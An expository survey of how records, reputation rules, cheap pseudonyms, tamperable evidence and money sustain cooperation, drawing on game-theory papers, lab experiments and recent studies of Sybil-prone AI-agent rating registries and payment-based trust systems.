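Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020), in *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records*, study a population in which newcomers with clean records keep replacing older players. Each player's record counts defections, some of them errors, and the player becomes bad for life when the count reaches K. Two good players cooperate when they meet, and in every other match both players defect. If K is too low, errors turn nearly everyone bad, and if it is too high, players can cheat many times before they become bad.

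Consider a good player who is one defection away from becoming bad. Let μ be the share of good players and γ the chance of surviving to the next period, which takes the place of δ. Ignoring errors, this player earns 1 and stays good with probability μ. Otherwise he meets a bad player, defects, and earns nothing from then on. Being good is therefore worth V = μ/(1 − γμ). He could protect his record by cooperating with the bad player at a cost of l, so he defects only if γV ≤ l. For long-lived players this means

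μ ≤ l/(1 + l).

The share of good players must also exceed g, or newcomers would cheat. With g = 0.5 and l = 2, at most two thirds of the players can be good, so at most 4/9 of matches end in mutual cooperation. If g is above l/(1 + l), no rule of this type sustains a positive share of cooperators when lives are long and errors are rare.

More elaborate rules do better. Clark and colleagues (2021) also use Ellison's separate games and obtain nearly full cooperation whenever g is below both 1 and l. If g is 1 or more, cooperation requires l > g + g², so with g = 1.5, l must exceed 3.75. These results, like Fudenberg and Wolitzky's on constant noise, are for coordination-proof equilibria.

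In the strategies for large g, newcomers start by defecting and begin to cooperate with cooperators only after a certain number of recorded defections. Players who are close to becoming permanent defectors cooperate with everyone, even known defectors, because they have the most to lose from another recorded defection. This helps to keep the number of permanent defectors down. It is hard to imagine a community arriving at such a rule by itself.

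### Adding context, or a way to leave

A second-order record removes the need for g < l. Since bad players always defect, the partner's action shows whether a defection was justified. The record only has to label players bad if they defect against a partner who cooperates. A good player whose partner defects stays good, whether that player defects or cooperates.

Clark and colleagues prove in their 2021 paper that second-order records can sustain nearly full cooperation in any prisoner's dilemma when lives are long and errors are rare. Unlike Heller and Mohlin's players, theirs see a partner's whole record, so they can track who is in good standing. The record need not include what the partner's partners had done to other people.

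eBay's ratings are close to a first-order record, because a buyer can't see how a seller's past partners behaved. Airbnb users can look up what people wrote about the guests or hosts who rated them, which supplies some of the missing context. This information may be harder to collect honestly. As with blacklists, people have no reason to lie when they report only on a partner's conduct, but a second-order system also uses reports that bear on the reporter's own standing.

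First-order records are enough if players can walk away. Suppose either partner can cancel a match, which gives both a payoff e between 0 and 1. Good players cancel when they meet someone with a recorded defection, and canceling leaves no mark. Nobody wants to cancel on an honest partner, because e is less than 1. Ann now loses 1 − e per period by cheating, so she stays honest if

δ ≥ g/(g + 1 − e).

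With g = 1 and e = 0.2, the threshold is 0.56 for any l. A buyer who avoids a badly rated seller punishes the seller this way. Records of one side's actions are also enough when only that side can cheat, as in most online sales. So the failure of first-order records when g ≥ l applies mainly to dealings where both sides can cheat and neither can leave.

### When a credit record should be vague

Lenders also use records to decide whom to trust, but credit bureaus usually delete old defaults. Bhaskar and Thomas (2019), in *Community Enforcement of Trust with Bounded Memory*, find that if records go back only a limited time, making them too precise can destroy trust.

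Suppose a borrower gains 1 from a loan he repays and 3 from one he doesn't, and his discount factor is δ = 0.9. Lenders refuse anyone who has defaulted in the last five periods. He repays because defaulting would gain him 2 now, but he would lose five periods of loans worth 3.69 today.

A borrower in the last period of his exclusion will have a clean record next period, so he has as much to lose from a new default as someone who has never defaulted. A lender who can see the date of the default will realize this and offer him a loan. If all lenders do so, exclusion lasts only four periods. The same reasoning then applies to borrowers in the fourth period, and so on. When exclusion has shrunk to two periods, a defaulter loses only 1.71 from it, so borrowers stop repaying.

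A vaguer record prevents this. Suppose lenders learn only *whether* a borrower defaulted in the last five periods. Someone who defaulted recently would default again if he got a loan, because another default would add little to his already long exclusion. In the example, borrowers in their first three periods of exclusion would default and those in the last two would repay. If equal numbers are in each period, a lender loses money on the group unless a default costs less than two thirds of what a repaid loan earns. Lenders can't tell which borrowers would repay, so they exclude the whole group for the full five periods.

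The negative result applies to equilibria that survive small private differences in people's payoffs. This requirement rules out schemes in which lenders turn down profitable loans only because they are exactly indifferent. A related discussion paper, *The Design of Credit Information Systems* (Bhaskar and Thomas, 2017), shows that it can even help to put repeat defaulters in the same category as people who have never defaulted.

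### How biologists assign reputations

Evolutionary biologists study the same problem under the name indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped others. In their standard model, a donor can give up a payoff c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. Observers then judge the donor by a shared rule. Three well-known rules differ in how they treat a donor who meets a recipient already judged bad.

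| Rule | Helps good | Refuses good | Helps bad | Refuses bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | Good | Bad |
| Simple standing | Good | Bad | Good | Good |
| Stern judging | Good | Bad | Bad | Good |

Image scoring uses a first-order record. When both players can give, the game is a prisoner's dilemma with g = l = c/(b − c), exactly on the boundary between g < l and g > l. A donor gives up the same amount and earns the same reputation whoever the recipient is, so the donor has no strict reason to help only good recipients. Clark and colleagues (2020) conclude that the usual choice of game has hidden the difference between the two cases.

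Standing and stern judging do give donors such a reason. Both belong to the "leading eight", a set of rules that robustly support cooperation even when the verdict may also depend on the donor's own reputation, which makes eight situations to judge. Under all eight rules, helping a good recipient is good and refusing one is bad, whatever the donor's reputation, and a good donor who refuses a bad recipient stays good. This fixes five verdicts and leaves three free, giving 2³ = 8 rules. The good/bad rule from the start of the section follows the same principle.

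These rules work poorly when observers disagree. Suppose Ann refuses to help Bob. Under stern judging, an observer who thinks Bob is bad approves of Ann, while one who thinks he is good condemns her. The observers now disagree about Ann as well as Bob, which will affect how they judge whoever deals with her next.

Let d be the chance that two observers disagree about a random player, and suppose each misjudges an action with probability 0.01. One of them alone makes a mistake with probability 0.0198, so after everyone has been a donor once more, the chance of disagreement is

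d′ = 0.9802d + 0.0198(1 − d).

If the two observers start in full agreement, d rises to about a quarter after 17 rounds and approaches one half, the level at which they agree no more often than by chance. Under image scoring, d stays at 0.0198 because observers can judge Ann without an opinion of Bob. Simple standing lies in between because opinions of Bob matter only when Ann refuses him.

A shared public record solves this problem, but an institution has to keep it. Without one, judging Ann requires knowing Bob's reputation, which depends on how he treated people with reputations of their own, and so on. Clark and colleagues doubt that many groups have this much information. They suggest that disagreement would do little harm to their own first-order rule as long as each partner learns the other's opinion before acting.

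Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, extend reputation rules to groups, assuming that everyone has the same opinions. Three people meet, and each can contribute 1 to a common pool, which is multiplied by a factor r and split equally. With r = 2, they find 656 stable combinations of a judging rule and a cooperative strategy. With r = 1.1, 128 remain, and these still achieve over 90 percent of the highest possible payoff.

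All 128 follow a principle that Wei and colleagues summarize as "all good, help; one bad, halt". Players contribute if both of the others are good, and a good player withholds the contribution if exactly one is bad. It might seem more natural to stop only when everyone else is bad, but that would let a lone free rider live off the group. What players do when both of the others are bad hardly matters, because such groups are rare while most people are good. (GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked to judge the same situations, mostly approved of contributing whatever the others' reputations.)

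In the standard two-player model, the share of good reputations settles at the same level wherever it starts. For groups, the final level depends on the starting share in 12 of the 128 combinations. If too few people are good at the start, nearly everyone ends up bad, because bad players need to meet two good partners at once to redeem themselves and almost never do. Wei and colleagues did not find this dependence when observers wrongly condemned people about as rarely as they wrongly cleared them.

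## Records that can be erased, forged or abandoned

A bad label deters cheating only if it stays with the cheater. On many websites, anyone can abandon an account with a bad record and register again under a new name, which is called whitewashing. People may also be able to delete unfavorable evidence from their records or forge favorable evidence.

### Why newcomers pay dues

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, describe a woman who told an online support group that she had an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend. When the members discovered she was lying, she moved to other groups with new stories, the last of which was that she was dying of AIDS.

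In their model, g = l = 1 and everyone can see the full history of every identity, but a new identity costs nothing. Each period, a fraction α of the players leaves and as many newcomers arrive. Players discount the future only because they might leave, so 1 − α replaces δ.

The good/bad rule no longer works when players can register new names. Ann can cheat, register again, and meet a partner who cooperates because her new name has no defections on record. Nobody can be made worse off than a newcomer, because anyone can become one, so the only way to deter cheating is to treat newcomers badly enough that established players don't want to start over.

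Friedman and Resnick propose that newcomers "pay their dues". When a newcomer meets a veteran (an established player), the newcomer cooperates and the veteran uses a public random number to defect with probability q. In all other matches, both players cooperate.

Suppose Ann is a veteran in a large population. Cheating gains her 1 today. If she stays in the game, she must then spend a period as a newcomer. She will probably meet a veteran and may lose 2 in dues, and she can't collect dues herself. Taking these chances together, she stays honest if

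(1 − α)(2 − α)q ≥ 1.

If players stay for 20 periods on average (α = 0.05), veterans must collect dues about 54 percent of the time. Each time, the newcomer loses 2 and the veteran gains 1, so the pair is worse off by 1. The average payoff in the population is

1 − α/(2 − α),

which is 0.974 in this example. Over a lifetime, each player loses about half of what one honest match pays.

Punishing newcomers who have done nothing wrong seems wasteful, but it is hard to avoid when people make mistakes. If nobody ever made mistakes, the group could trust newcomers until someone cheated and then defect forever. With mistakes, it could punish newcomers only in periods that follow a defection. But in a large population someone defects by mistake in almost every period, so newcomers would nearly always be punished anyway.

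Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does noticeably better than dues when mistakes are rare but the population is large enough for several mistakes to happen each period. Dues discourage people from starting over while wasting relatively little, because a veteran receives part of what a newcomer gives up. If both players defected instead, the pair would lose 2 rather than 1. The remaining loss disappears only as lifetimes grow without limit.

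Some eBay sellers imposed dues on new buyers by waiting for their checks to clear before shipping, but shipped to established buyers immediately. In online trades of cards for the game Magic, the trader without a reputation had to send a card first.

A website could charge an entry fee instead. If it shares the money among existing members, the fee wastes nothing, but the payments give members a reason to stay after they have lost interest. If the site keeps the money, a fee high enough to deter rich players from cheating may exclude poor ones. Suppose players stay for ten periods on average and money matters a hundred times less to the rich than to the poor. A fee that outweighs a rich player's gain of 1 from cheating would cost a poor player more than 100, while a lifetime of cooperation is worth only about 10.

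Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person a single certified pseudonym per community. Players cooperate with certified partners in good standing and defect against anyone without a certificate. Members can remain anonymous because a blind signature, a cryptographic method, lets the issuer certify a pseudonym without seeing it. The scheme restores almost full cooperation, but it assumes that everyone already has a digital key tied to their true identity, so someone must still check that no one applies under two identities.

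### Partners who can walk away

The same problem arises without any records if people can leave a partner they have cheated. A borrower can default, move to another city, and find a lender who knows nothing about the default.

*Voluntarily Separable Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, 2008) studies a large population in which partners stay together until one of them leaves or dies. People without a partner are matched at random, and neither knows what the other did before. There is no equilibrium in which everyone cooperates from the first meeting, because a player could then earn 1 + g every period by cheating each new partner and leaving.

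One solution is for new partners to defect for T periods before they start to cooperate, and to separate if either departs from this plan. Wolitzky works out how long the opening must be when each pair survives to the next period with probability γ and both partners die together. Measured as an average per period, starting a new partnership is worth γ^T. A player who is already in a cooperating partnership earns 1. By cheating, the player would get 1 + g in the current period, which has a weight of 1 − γ, and would then have to start over. Cheating doesn't pay if

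(1 − γ)(1 + g) + γ × γ^T ≤ 1,

which rearranges to

γ^(T+1) ≤ γ − (1 − γ)g.

With γ = 0.95 and g = 1, the right-hand side is 0.90. One opening period is just too short, since 0.95² is 0.9025, but two are enough, since 0.95³ is 0.857. Players then earn 0.95², or about 0.90 per period. (Wolitzky's theorem gives the payoff as γ^(T+1), which would be 0.86, but his own payoff formula yields γ^T, in agreement with Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara.)

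This loss is larger than under cheap pseudonyms, where players with the same temptation and lifespan averaged 0.974. New partners both get nothing during the opening periods, whereas dues benefit the veteran. Separation also hurts the victim, who must repeat the opening periods with someone else, while under cheap pseudonyms a veteran whose partner cheats and changes names keeps a good record.

The loss is smaller if some people cooperate immediately and others wait. In an example from Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara, g is about 0.09, l is about 0.02, and a pair survives each period with probability 0.90. Nearly nine in ten players looking for a partner cooperate from the first meeting, while the rest defect once before they are willing to cooperate. Two players of different kinds separate after one period, so leaving a good partner is risky because the next one may be of a different kind.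 The average payoff is about 0.99, compared with 0.90 if everyone waited one period.

Players who always defect would ruin contagion strategies, but here they too can help by making a good partner harder to replace. Wolitzky describes a result by Ghosh and Ray (1996) in which everyone else can cooperate immediately if the share of defectors is neither too small nor too large. If it is too small, players aren't afraid to leave a partner, and if it is too large, trusting a new one isn't worthwhile.

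Even a little information about a player's past can shorten the period in which new partners build trust. In *Voluntarily Separable Prisoner's Dilemma with Reference Letters*, players can write a letter for a partner once they have begun to cooperate. New partners can't verify the letter's claims, but they build trust faster when there is one.

### Deleting and inventing evidence

A player who keeps the same name may still be able to tamper with their record. For example, a firm might persuade customers to take down bad reviews or write good ones. Pei (2025), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, proves that if players can tamper freely, those who live long enough will almost never cooperate.

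Suppose Ann can delete anything from her record but can't add to it. Whatever happens in today's match, she can delete the new entry and keep the record she had, so her prospects never get worse. Cooperating lowers her payoff today by at least the smaller of g and l, so she does it only if it improves her prospects enough to make up for that loss. But her prospects can't keep improving by that much, because she can never get more than 1 + g per period. Once her record is nearly as good as it can get, she has no reason to cooperate.

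Pei's proof limits the expected number of periods in which she cooperates to

[δ/(1 − δ)] × (1 + g)/min(g, l).

Here δ is her time discount factor multiplied by her chance of surviving each period. If g = l = 1 and the time discount factor is 0.95, she cooperates in at most 38 periods, however long she lives. That is less than 4 percent of an average life of 1,000 periods.

Suppose that Ann can add entries but can't delete any. Her prospects never get better, because she could already have added any entry that would make her record more attractive later. She is deterred from cheating only if a defection makes her prospects worse. But if monitoring is noisy, cooperating sometimes produces the same bad signal as defecting, so her prospects get worse on average even when she cooperates, and they can't keep getting worse forever. If each signal is wrong one time in ten, the limit in the example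 rises from 38 periods to 342, but it still doesn't depend on her lifespan.

Without noise, forged praise does no harm, because players can adopt the rule of cooperating only when neither record contains a defection, and adding praise to a record doesn't hide its defections.

The theorem applies to players who live much longer than they plan ahead. If Ann cared equally about every period of a long life, the limit of 38 would not apply, although she still couldn't cooperate all the time. With g = l = 1, players who can erase signals cooperate at most about 86 percent of the time, whatever their lifespan and patience. Pei also assumes that tampering is free and that players who can add signals can add as many as they like. He leaves open whether the result holds if they can add only a few per period.

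Players with shorter lives can sometimes do better. Suppose they can erase signals. Players without a good signal are juniors, and the rest are seniors. Seniors always defect. Juniors cooperate with seniors, and with some probability with other juniors, because a single good signal makes them seniors.

With g = 1, l = 0.2, accurate signals and a time discount of 0.95, about 10 percent of all actions are cooperative if players live for ten periods on average. If they live for 200 periods on average, only about one player in 200 is a junior, so a senior rarely meets anyone to exploit. The discounted value of being a senior is then about 0.17, less than the 0.2 that a junior gives up by cooperating with a senior, so nobody cooperates under this scheme.

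Such schemes require g > l when players can erase signals. This reverses the condition for honest first-order records, which can give players a strict reason to cooperate only if g < l. A player with the best possible record has nothing to gain from cooperating, so they always defect. If g ≤ l, others have no stronger reason to cooperate with that player than with anyone else, so a good record brings no reward. Pei proves that everyone then defects in every equilibrium that survives small private differences in payoffs. When players can add noisy signals instead, cooperation requires g < l, as with honest records.

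If players can erase signals, the limit of 86 percent still applies no matter how often a website wipes randomly chosen records to create more juniors.

### Ratings that cost less than a cent

ERC-8004 is a standard for public registries where AI agents list themselves and others rate them. The registries are on blockchains, shared ledgers that no single company controls, so anyone can register an agent or leave a rating. The agent's owner and authorized operators can't rate it, but can easily get around this by opening another account. This makes the registries vulnerable to a Sybil attack, in which one actor uses many identities, for instance to vouch for itself.

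In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected all registrations and ratings on three blockchains from the launch in early 2026 to May 13. By then the registries listed 173,473 agents.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of a fabricated rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
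| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents left without feedback after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

A rating costs only the fee for recording it on the blockchain. On all three, a single top rating is enough to lift the median agent's average above 90 out of 100. The registry doesn't enforce a maximum or minimum score. One agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average down to zero.

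Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybils by checking which account first sent money to each reviewer and flagging reviewers who traced back to the same source. Shared funding doesn't prove shared control, because a company may fund accounts for many unrelated customers. But reviewers in the largest groups also gave the same scores and tags to one agent after another, which looks more like automation than independent reviewing.

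Some of the suspect ratings were unfavorable. Among agents that also had other feedback, removing the flagged ratings typically lowered scores by 11 points on Ethereum but raised them by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. In Pei's model, players can add signals only to their own records, whereas these registries also let people damage a rival's record.

The ratings contain little evidence that reviewers had used the agents. On each blockchain, at least 98.7 percent of ratings included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2 percent of reviewers had made any payment of the kind agents usually accept.

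These figures come from a very young market. Only 3 to 15 percent of registered agents, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file that listed a service. The median agent on Base with traceable payments had received only $0.70, but that is still 259 times the cost of a fake rating. Xiong and colleagues didn't examine whether anyone lost money because of manipulated scores. Manipulation would become more profitable if agents handled larger payments and the cost of a rating stayed the same.

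They recommend tying each rating to a verifiable payment or task, using medians instead of averages, and making a rating more expensive when more money depends on it. They would also limit the influence of each principal rather than each account.

### Making fakes expensive

Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Anduin*, rate sellers by the payments they receive instead of by reviews. The data cover 66 million payments by AI agents between March and August 2026, worth $6.1 million in total, with a median of one cent.

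A fraudulent seller can pay itself from thousands of accounts, so counting a seller's customers would not be enough. Anduin therefore starts from sellers the buyer already uses, finds their other customers, and then finds the other sellers those customers have paid. A connection counts only as much as the smallest payment total along it. Suppose Ann has spent $10 with a seller she knows, and Bob has spent $4 there and $50 with a new seller. The connection through Bob then adds $4 to the new seller's rating.

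If Bob is a fake account that belongs to the new seller, the seller keeps the $50 but loses the $4, which went to an honest business. In tests on 813 buyers, manipulating a rating under Anduin cost about 20 percent of what the targeted buyers had spent, compared with 0.9 percent under a standard recommendation method. Anduin's top-ranked seller was also the one the buyer chose next for 23.6 percent of buyers, compared with 3.7 percent when sellers were ranked by their number of customers.

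Twenty percent may not be much money. The average buyer in the data had spent about $37, so at the same share, an attack on that buyer would cost around $7. The protection also holds only if the attacker doesn't own any of the sellers the buyer already uses, since payments to those would be free as well. And a payment shows only that someone bought a service, so customers who were cheated once still count in the seller's favor.

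New sellers have a harder time because Anduin can't rate them until they share a customer with one of the buyer's existing sellers.

### Limiting what a fake can steal

Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026), in *AgentValve*, assume that fake identities will exist and try to limit the damage they do. Each agent trusts certain others up to a fixed amount of money. A payment goes through only if a chain of trust connects the buyer to the seller and every link has enough unused capacity. The payment reserves that capacity until the buyer reports back. A good or neutral report releases it, and a bad one removes it permanently.

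Suppose honest agents have two trust links, each worth $10, to accounts controlled by a thief. Any payment from an honest agent to the thief's accounts must use one of these links, so honest agents can have at most $20 at risk. The thief can create thousands of accounts that trust one another with millions of dollars, but this doesn't raise the limit. In simulated attacks with up to 10,000 fake identities, the amount at risk stayed within the limit.

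A malicious buyer could use false complaints to destroy trust among honest agents. AgentValve makes this costly by requiring the buyer to pay honest sellers first and by limiting chain length. If a chain can have at most four links, the buyer can destroy at most three dollars of trust between honest agents for each dollar paid to honest sellers.

Honest agents can still lose whatever they have entrusted to a thief, so the limit is low only if they keep it low. Approving a common payment costs between $0.04 and $0.21 at Ethereum's prices, which is more than the median payment in Ramji and colleagues' data. AgentValve also needs some accounts, called TrustRoots, that are honest from the start. A new seller that nobody trusts yet can pay a TrustRoot for an initial amount of trust, so honest newcomers still have to pay dues.

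## Money as a substitute for records

Cheaters can escape a bad rating by changing their names, but money doesn't have this weakness. Suppose nobody can counterfeit tokens and, apart from a few handed out at the start, people can get one only by helping someone. A person who knows nothing about Ann except that she has a token can infer that she has probably helped somebody and hasn't yet been helped in return. Changing her name would gain her nothing, because a newcomer without a token has to help somebody before getting help.

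### A helping game with tokens

In a very large population, players meet in random pairs each period. One player in each pair, chosen at random, can help the other, which lowers the helper's payoff by c and raises the recipient's by a larger amount, b. Half of the players start with a token, and nobody can hold more than one. Players without a token help anyone who gives them one in return, and nobody helps for free. The tokens have no other use.

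Players therefore help only when the recipient has a token and the helper does not. Each condition holds half the time, so they help in a quarter of all meetings.

Let V₁ be the expected discounted payoff of a player with a token and V₀ that of a player without one. In any period, the first has a 1/4 chance of spending the token and the second has a 1/4 chance of earning one:

V₁ = ¼(b + δV₀) + ¾δV₁

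V₀ = ¼(−c + δV₁) + ¾δV₀

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives the value of a token:

V₁ − V₀ = (b + c)/(4 − 2δ).

A helper pays c now and has the token from the next period on. Helping is worthwhile if δ(V₁ − V₀) ≥ c, which rearranges to

δ ≥ 4c/(b + 3c).

With b = 3 and c = 1, δ must be at least 2/3. Recipients are always willing to pay, because a token is never worth more than (b + c)/2, which is less than b. But there is also an equilibrium in which tokens are worthless, because a player has no reason to accept a token if nobody else does.

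With full public records, players can help everyone who has never wrongly refused, and never again help anyone who has. A player in good standing earns (b − c)/2 per period on average, so helping is worthwhile if

c ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × (b − c)/2, or equivalently δ ≥ 2c/(b + c).

In the example, δ of 1/2 is enough, and players help in every meeting.

| b = 3, c = 1 | δ needed | Meetings with help | Average payoff per period |
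|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, at most one each | 0.67 | 25% | 0.25 |
| Tokens, at most two each | 0.84 | 44% | 0.44 |
| Full public records | 0.50 | 100% | 1 |

Tokens do worse than records because they leave out much of what a record shows. If Bob spends his token and needs help again before he has had a chance to help anyone, he looks the same as someone who always refuses to help. And if Ann already has a token, she can't earn credit by helping again.

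In the second row, players can hold up to two tokens, and there is one token per player on average. Fewer players lack a token or are unable to accept another, so players trade more often. But a player has to spend the first token before the second becomes useful, so it takes more patience to work for the second than for the first.

### Money as a primitive form of memory

Narayana Kocherlakota generalized this comparison in *Money is memory* (1998). He defines money as an object in fixed supply that people neither consume nor use in production, and memory as each person's knowledge of the full history of everyone with whom they have had direct or indirect contact. He proves that people can use memory to achieve any allocation they can achieve with money. The reverse isn't always true, so he regards money as a primitive form of memory.

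In *The Technological Role of Fiat Money*, Kocherlakota (1998) explains the argument with an example. John sells Paul apples and later uses the money to buy bananas from George. The money lets George know that John has already done something for somebody else. If George could look this up, he could give John the bananas as a gift.

People can turn any monetary economy into a gift economy by keeping an imaginary balance for each person, which rises when that person gives and falls when they receive. In the helping game, players could use these records to work out who would have held a token, and help in the same meetings as before. Their costs and future rewards would be the same, so anyone willing to help for a token would also help for a higher imaginary balance.

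Tokens can't always replace records. In the helping game, no arrangement with single tokens could produce help in every meeting, because a player in the best possible position has nothing to gain by giving up c to help.

The theorem assumes that people have no lasting private traits that a record might reveal. Kocherlakota gives the example of someone with a genetic predisposition to heart disease. An insurer who could see every medical purchase might guess this and refuse to sell insurance, whereas the customer's cash would reveal much less. Full records could therefore prevent some useful trades.

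A much shorter record may also be enough to replace money. Araujo and Camargo (2009) show in *Money versus Memory II* that players can achieve the best outcome if they see only a partner's recent actions and trading opportunities, without knowing anything about the partner's past partners. The opportunities matter because a player who hasn't helped anyone lately may not have had the chance.

The helping game simplifies the search models that Nobuhiro Kiyotaki and Randall Wright published in 1989 and 1993. In those models, traders meet at random and seldom find someone who both has what they want and wants what they have. Money lets them sell to one person and buy from another. Kocherlakota finds that money is a severely limited record in this kind of model, although it works perfectly as one in two other standard models of money.

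Search models usually have infinitely many anonymous traders, which rules out contagion because a victim's later refusals would almost never affect the original cheater. The case for money is less clear in finite populations.

### When contagion can replace money

In 2004 Luis Araujo adapted Kandori's and Ellison's arguments to monetary exchange. Patient players in a small enough population can exchange gifts without money, because one refusal would set off others. For a given level of patience, however, money becomes essential once the population is large enough.

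In the helping game with b = 3, c = 1 and 1,000 players, contagion deters a first refusal only if δ is at least about 0.94, while tokens work if δ is at least 2/3. Between these values, only tokens work. Above 0.94, contagion could in principle do better, since players would help in every meeting, whereas with tokens they help in only a quarter of them.

Duffy and Puzzello (2013), in *Gift Exchange versus Monetary Exchange*, work out the conditions for cooperation in a market where the person who wants a good asks for a quantity of it. As in Kandori's model, players must be willing both to cooperate and to punish. With the payoffs from their experiment, players can sustain the most efficient level of gifts if δ is at least 0.77 in a group of six and 0.83 in a group of 14.

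Regular meetings of the whole group make gifts easier to sustain. In 2007, Charalambos Aliprantis, Gabriele Camera and Daniela Puzzello published a study of economies in which players alternate between random pairs and a central market. Duffy and Puzzello use a version where everyone contributes to a common output and then sees the average. A player who has met a refusal stops contributing, so the average falls and everyone learns at once that someone has stopped. The required δ drops to about 0.64 for both group sizes. This works only in a finite group, because one person's contribution would not visibly change the average in an infinite population.

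Contagion can therefore make money unnecessary in theory, but it is much more fragile than money. One player who never helps would eventually destroy a gift economy based on permanent contagion. With tokens, that player spends any token he starts with and then gets no more help. If 1 percent of a large population never helped, the share of meetings with help would fall only from 25 to 24.5 percent. If a player refuses by accident, the pair misses one trade and no one else is affected.

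### Tokens as evidence on a network

People who don't trust each other's reports can also use tokens to pass on information. *Communication with tokens in repeated games on networks* (Wolitzky, 2015) studies players who deal repeatedly with fixed neighbors and see only what happens in their own relationships.

Suppose Bob deals with Ann and with Carol, who never meet each other. Each relationship is a prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.5, so Bob loses δ/(1 − δ) = 1 if a partner stops cooperating with him in the future. He would gain 1.4 by cheating Ann and 0.4 by cheating Carol. Ann can't deter him alone, but the two women could deter him together, because even if he cheated both, he would gain only 1.8 and lose 2. But Carol can learn how Bob treated Ann only from Bob, and he has no reason to tell her.

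Wolitzky solves this by giving tokens to Ann and Carol but none to Bob. After a period in which everyone cooperated, Ann sends a token to Bob, who passes it on to Carol. Carol adds one of her own and sends both back through him. Ann then confirms by sending a larger amount through Bob to Carol, who returns it the same way. If Bob has cheated Ann, she keeps her tokens, so he has none to pass on. Carol receives nothing and starts punishing him too. If he has cheated Carol, she adds nothing, and Ann notices that too few tokens return.

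Tokens can substitute for records because they are hard evidence. A player can hold tokens back but can't send more than he has, whereas he could always lie in a conversation. Wolitzky proves that players who can both talk and exchange tokens can achieve any payoffs they could sustain if everyone saw everything, on any connected network and with the same discount factor δ. Talk alone guarantees this only if the network stays connected whenever any one player is removed, so that news can bypass a liar.

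Tokens are a much better substitute for public records here than in the helping game, where they fell well short. Wolitzky's players know their neighbors and can send tokens back and forth many times before the next period. The tokens are also infinitely divisible, so players can halve the amounts each period and never run out. The result can fail if tokens are indivisible or if players don't know how many the others started with. Kocherlakota obtained a similar result in 2002 with money of different colors, but Wolitzky needs only one kind of token.

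Wolitzky's model shows how much information identical objects can carry if people follow a complicated enough scheme. He doesn't offer it as a theory of how people use money, and people don't follow such schemes in everyday purchases.

### Worthless tokens in the laboratory

Several experiments have tested whether people use tokens when they could, in theory, cooperate without them. In *Money and trust among strangers* (Camera, Casari and Bigoni, 2013), 448 students played a game in which one member of each pair could help the other at a cost. In half of the sessions, players also had tokens, which they were free to ignore and couldn't exchange for anything when the game ended. Each student played four long games in groups of two, four or eight, then a fifth in a group of 32.

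Without tokens, cooperation declined as groups grew, although the payoffs and the information about other players stayed the same. When tokens were available, players began to offer them for help and to demand them for giving it. Cooperation then remained stable across group sizes. Tokens nearly doubled how often players cooperated in groups of 32, but reduced cooperation by 19 percent in pairs.

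Tokens may have hurt pairs by discouraging free help. Camera and colleagues report that potential helpers gave help 45.6 percent of the time in sessions without tokens. In sessions with tokens, they sold help for a token 50.4 percent of the time when a trade was possible, but gave it away only 13.9 percent of the time when it wasn't. Two people who keep meeting can return each other's favors, so they have little to gain from tokens and may give less free help when they have them.

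The comparison between small groups and groups of 32 is imperfect because the large groups always came last, when players had more experience and may have grown used to either gifts or tokens. This matters less when comparing groups of 32 with and without tokens, since players in both had already played four games.

The results for small groups agree with an earlier experiment by two of the same researchers. In *The Coordination Value of Monetary Exchange*, Camera and Casari (2014) found that tokens made behavior more predictable and encouraged cooperation when players could trade. But Duffy and Puzzello point out that each group had only four members and that tokens didn't raise the overall rate of cooperation.

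Duffy and Puzzello's experiment let players choose how much to trade. In each pair, a consumer asked for a quantity of a good and could offer tokens for it, and the producer accepted or refused. If they traded q units, the producer lost q points and the consumer gained 7 ln(1 + q). The game continued with probability 5/6 after each period, and players with tokens could also trade them in a central market. The efficient quantity was 6 units, but in the equilibrium with money players would trade only 4, because producers had to wait to spend what they earned. Trading 4 units would still have achieved about 95 percent of the possible gains.

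| Group | Offers accepted | Average quantity traded | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 players, tokens | 51.1% | 4.2 | 43% |
| 6 players, no tokens | 50.5% | 1.2 | 27% |
| 14 players, tokens | 40.7% | 3.5 | 31% |
| 14 players, no tokens | 40.2% | 1.2 | 21% |

Tokens hardly changed how often producers agreed to trade, but they roughly tripled the amount traded. More than 95 percent of accepted offers included tokens, although players could have ignored them. Gains were well below the prediction because producers turned down about half or more of the offers. Often the consumer had asked for too much and offered too little in return.

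The sessions with and without tokens had different central meetings, which might have affected the results. Duffy and Puzzello therefore ran further sessions with 14 players, using the same central meeting rules with and without tokens and allowing counteroffers. Players achieved 52 percent of the possible gains with tokens and 20 percent without. Removing the central meeting from the sessions without tokens made little difference.

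The small gifts in the sessions without tokens are consistent with the theory. Since δ was 5/6, contagion could in principle have supported the efficient quantity of 6 units, but it could also have supported much smaller quantities. Tokens seem to have helped players settle on a better equilibrium. In the sessions without tokens, producers were less likely to accept an offer if they had been involved in a refusal earlier in the same game, as one would expect under contagion. Duffy and Puzzello found no clear effect of this kind in the original sessions with tokens.

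Unlike Camera and colleagues, they found that larger groups did worse even with tokens. But in both experiments, large groups did better with tokens than without them.

Money may also affect whether people choose to deal with strangers. Bigoni, Camera and Casari (2015), in *Money and the Scale of Cooperation*, let participants choose between a fixed partner and a larger group of strangers, where cooperation was worth more. Having money available led participants to interact on a larger scale.

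## Medieval merchants: coalitions, private judges and collective liability

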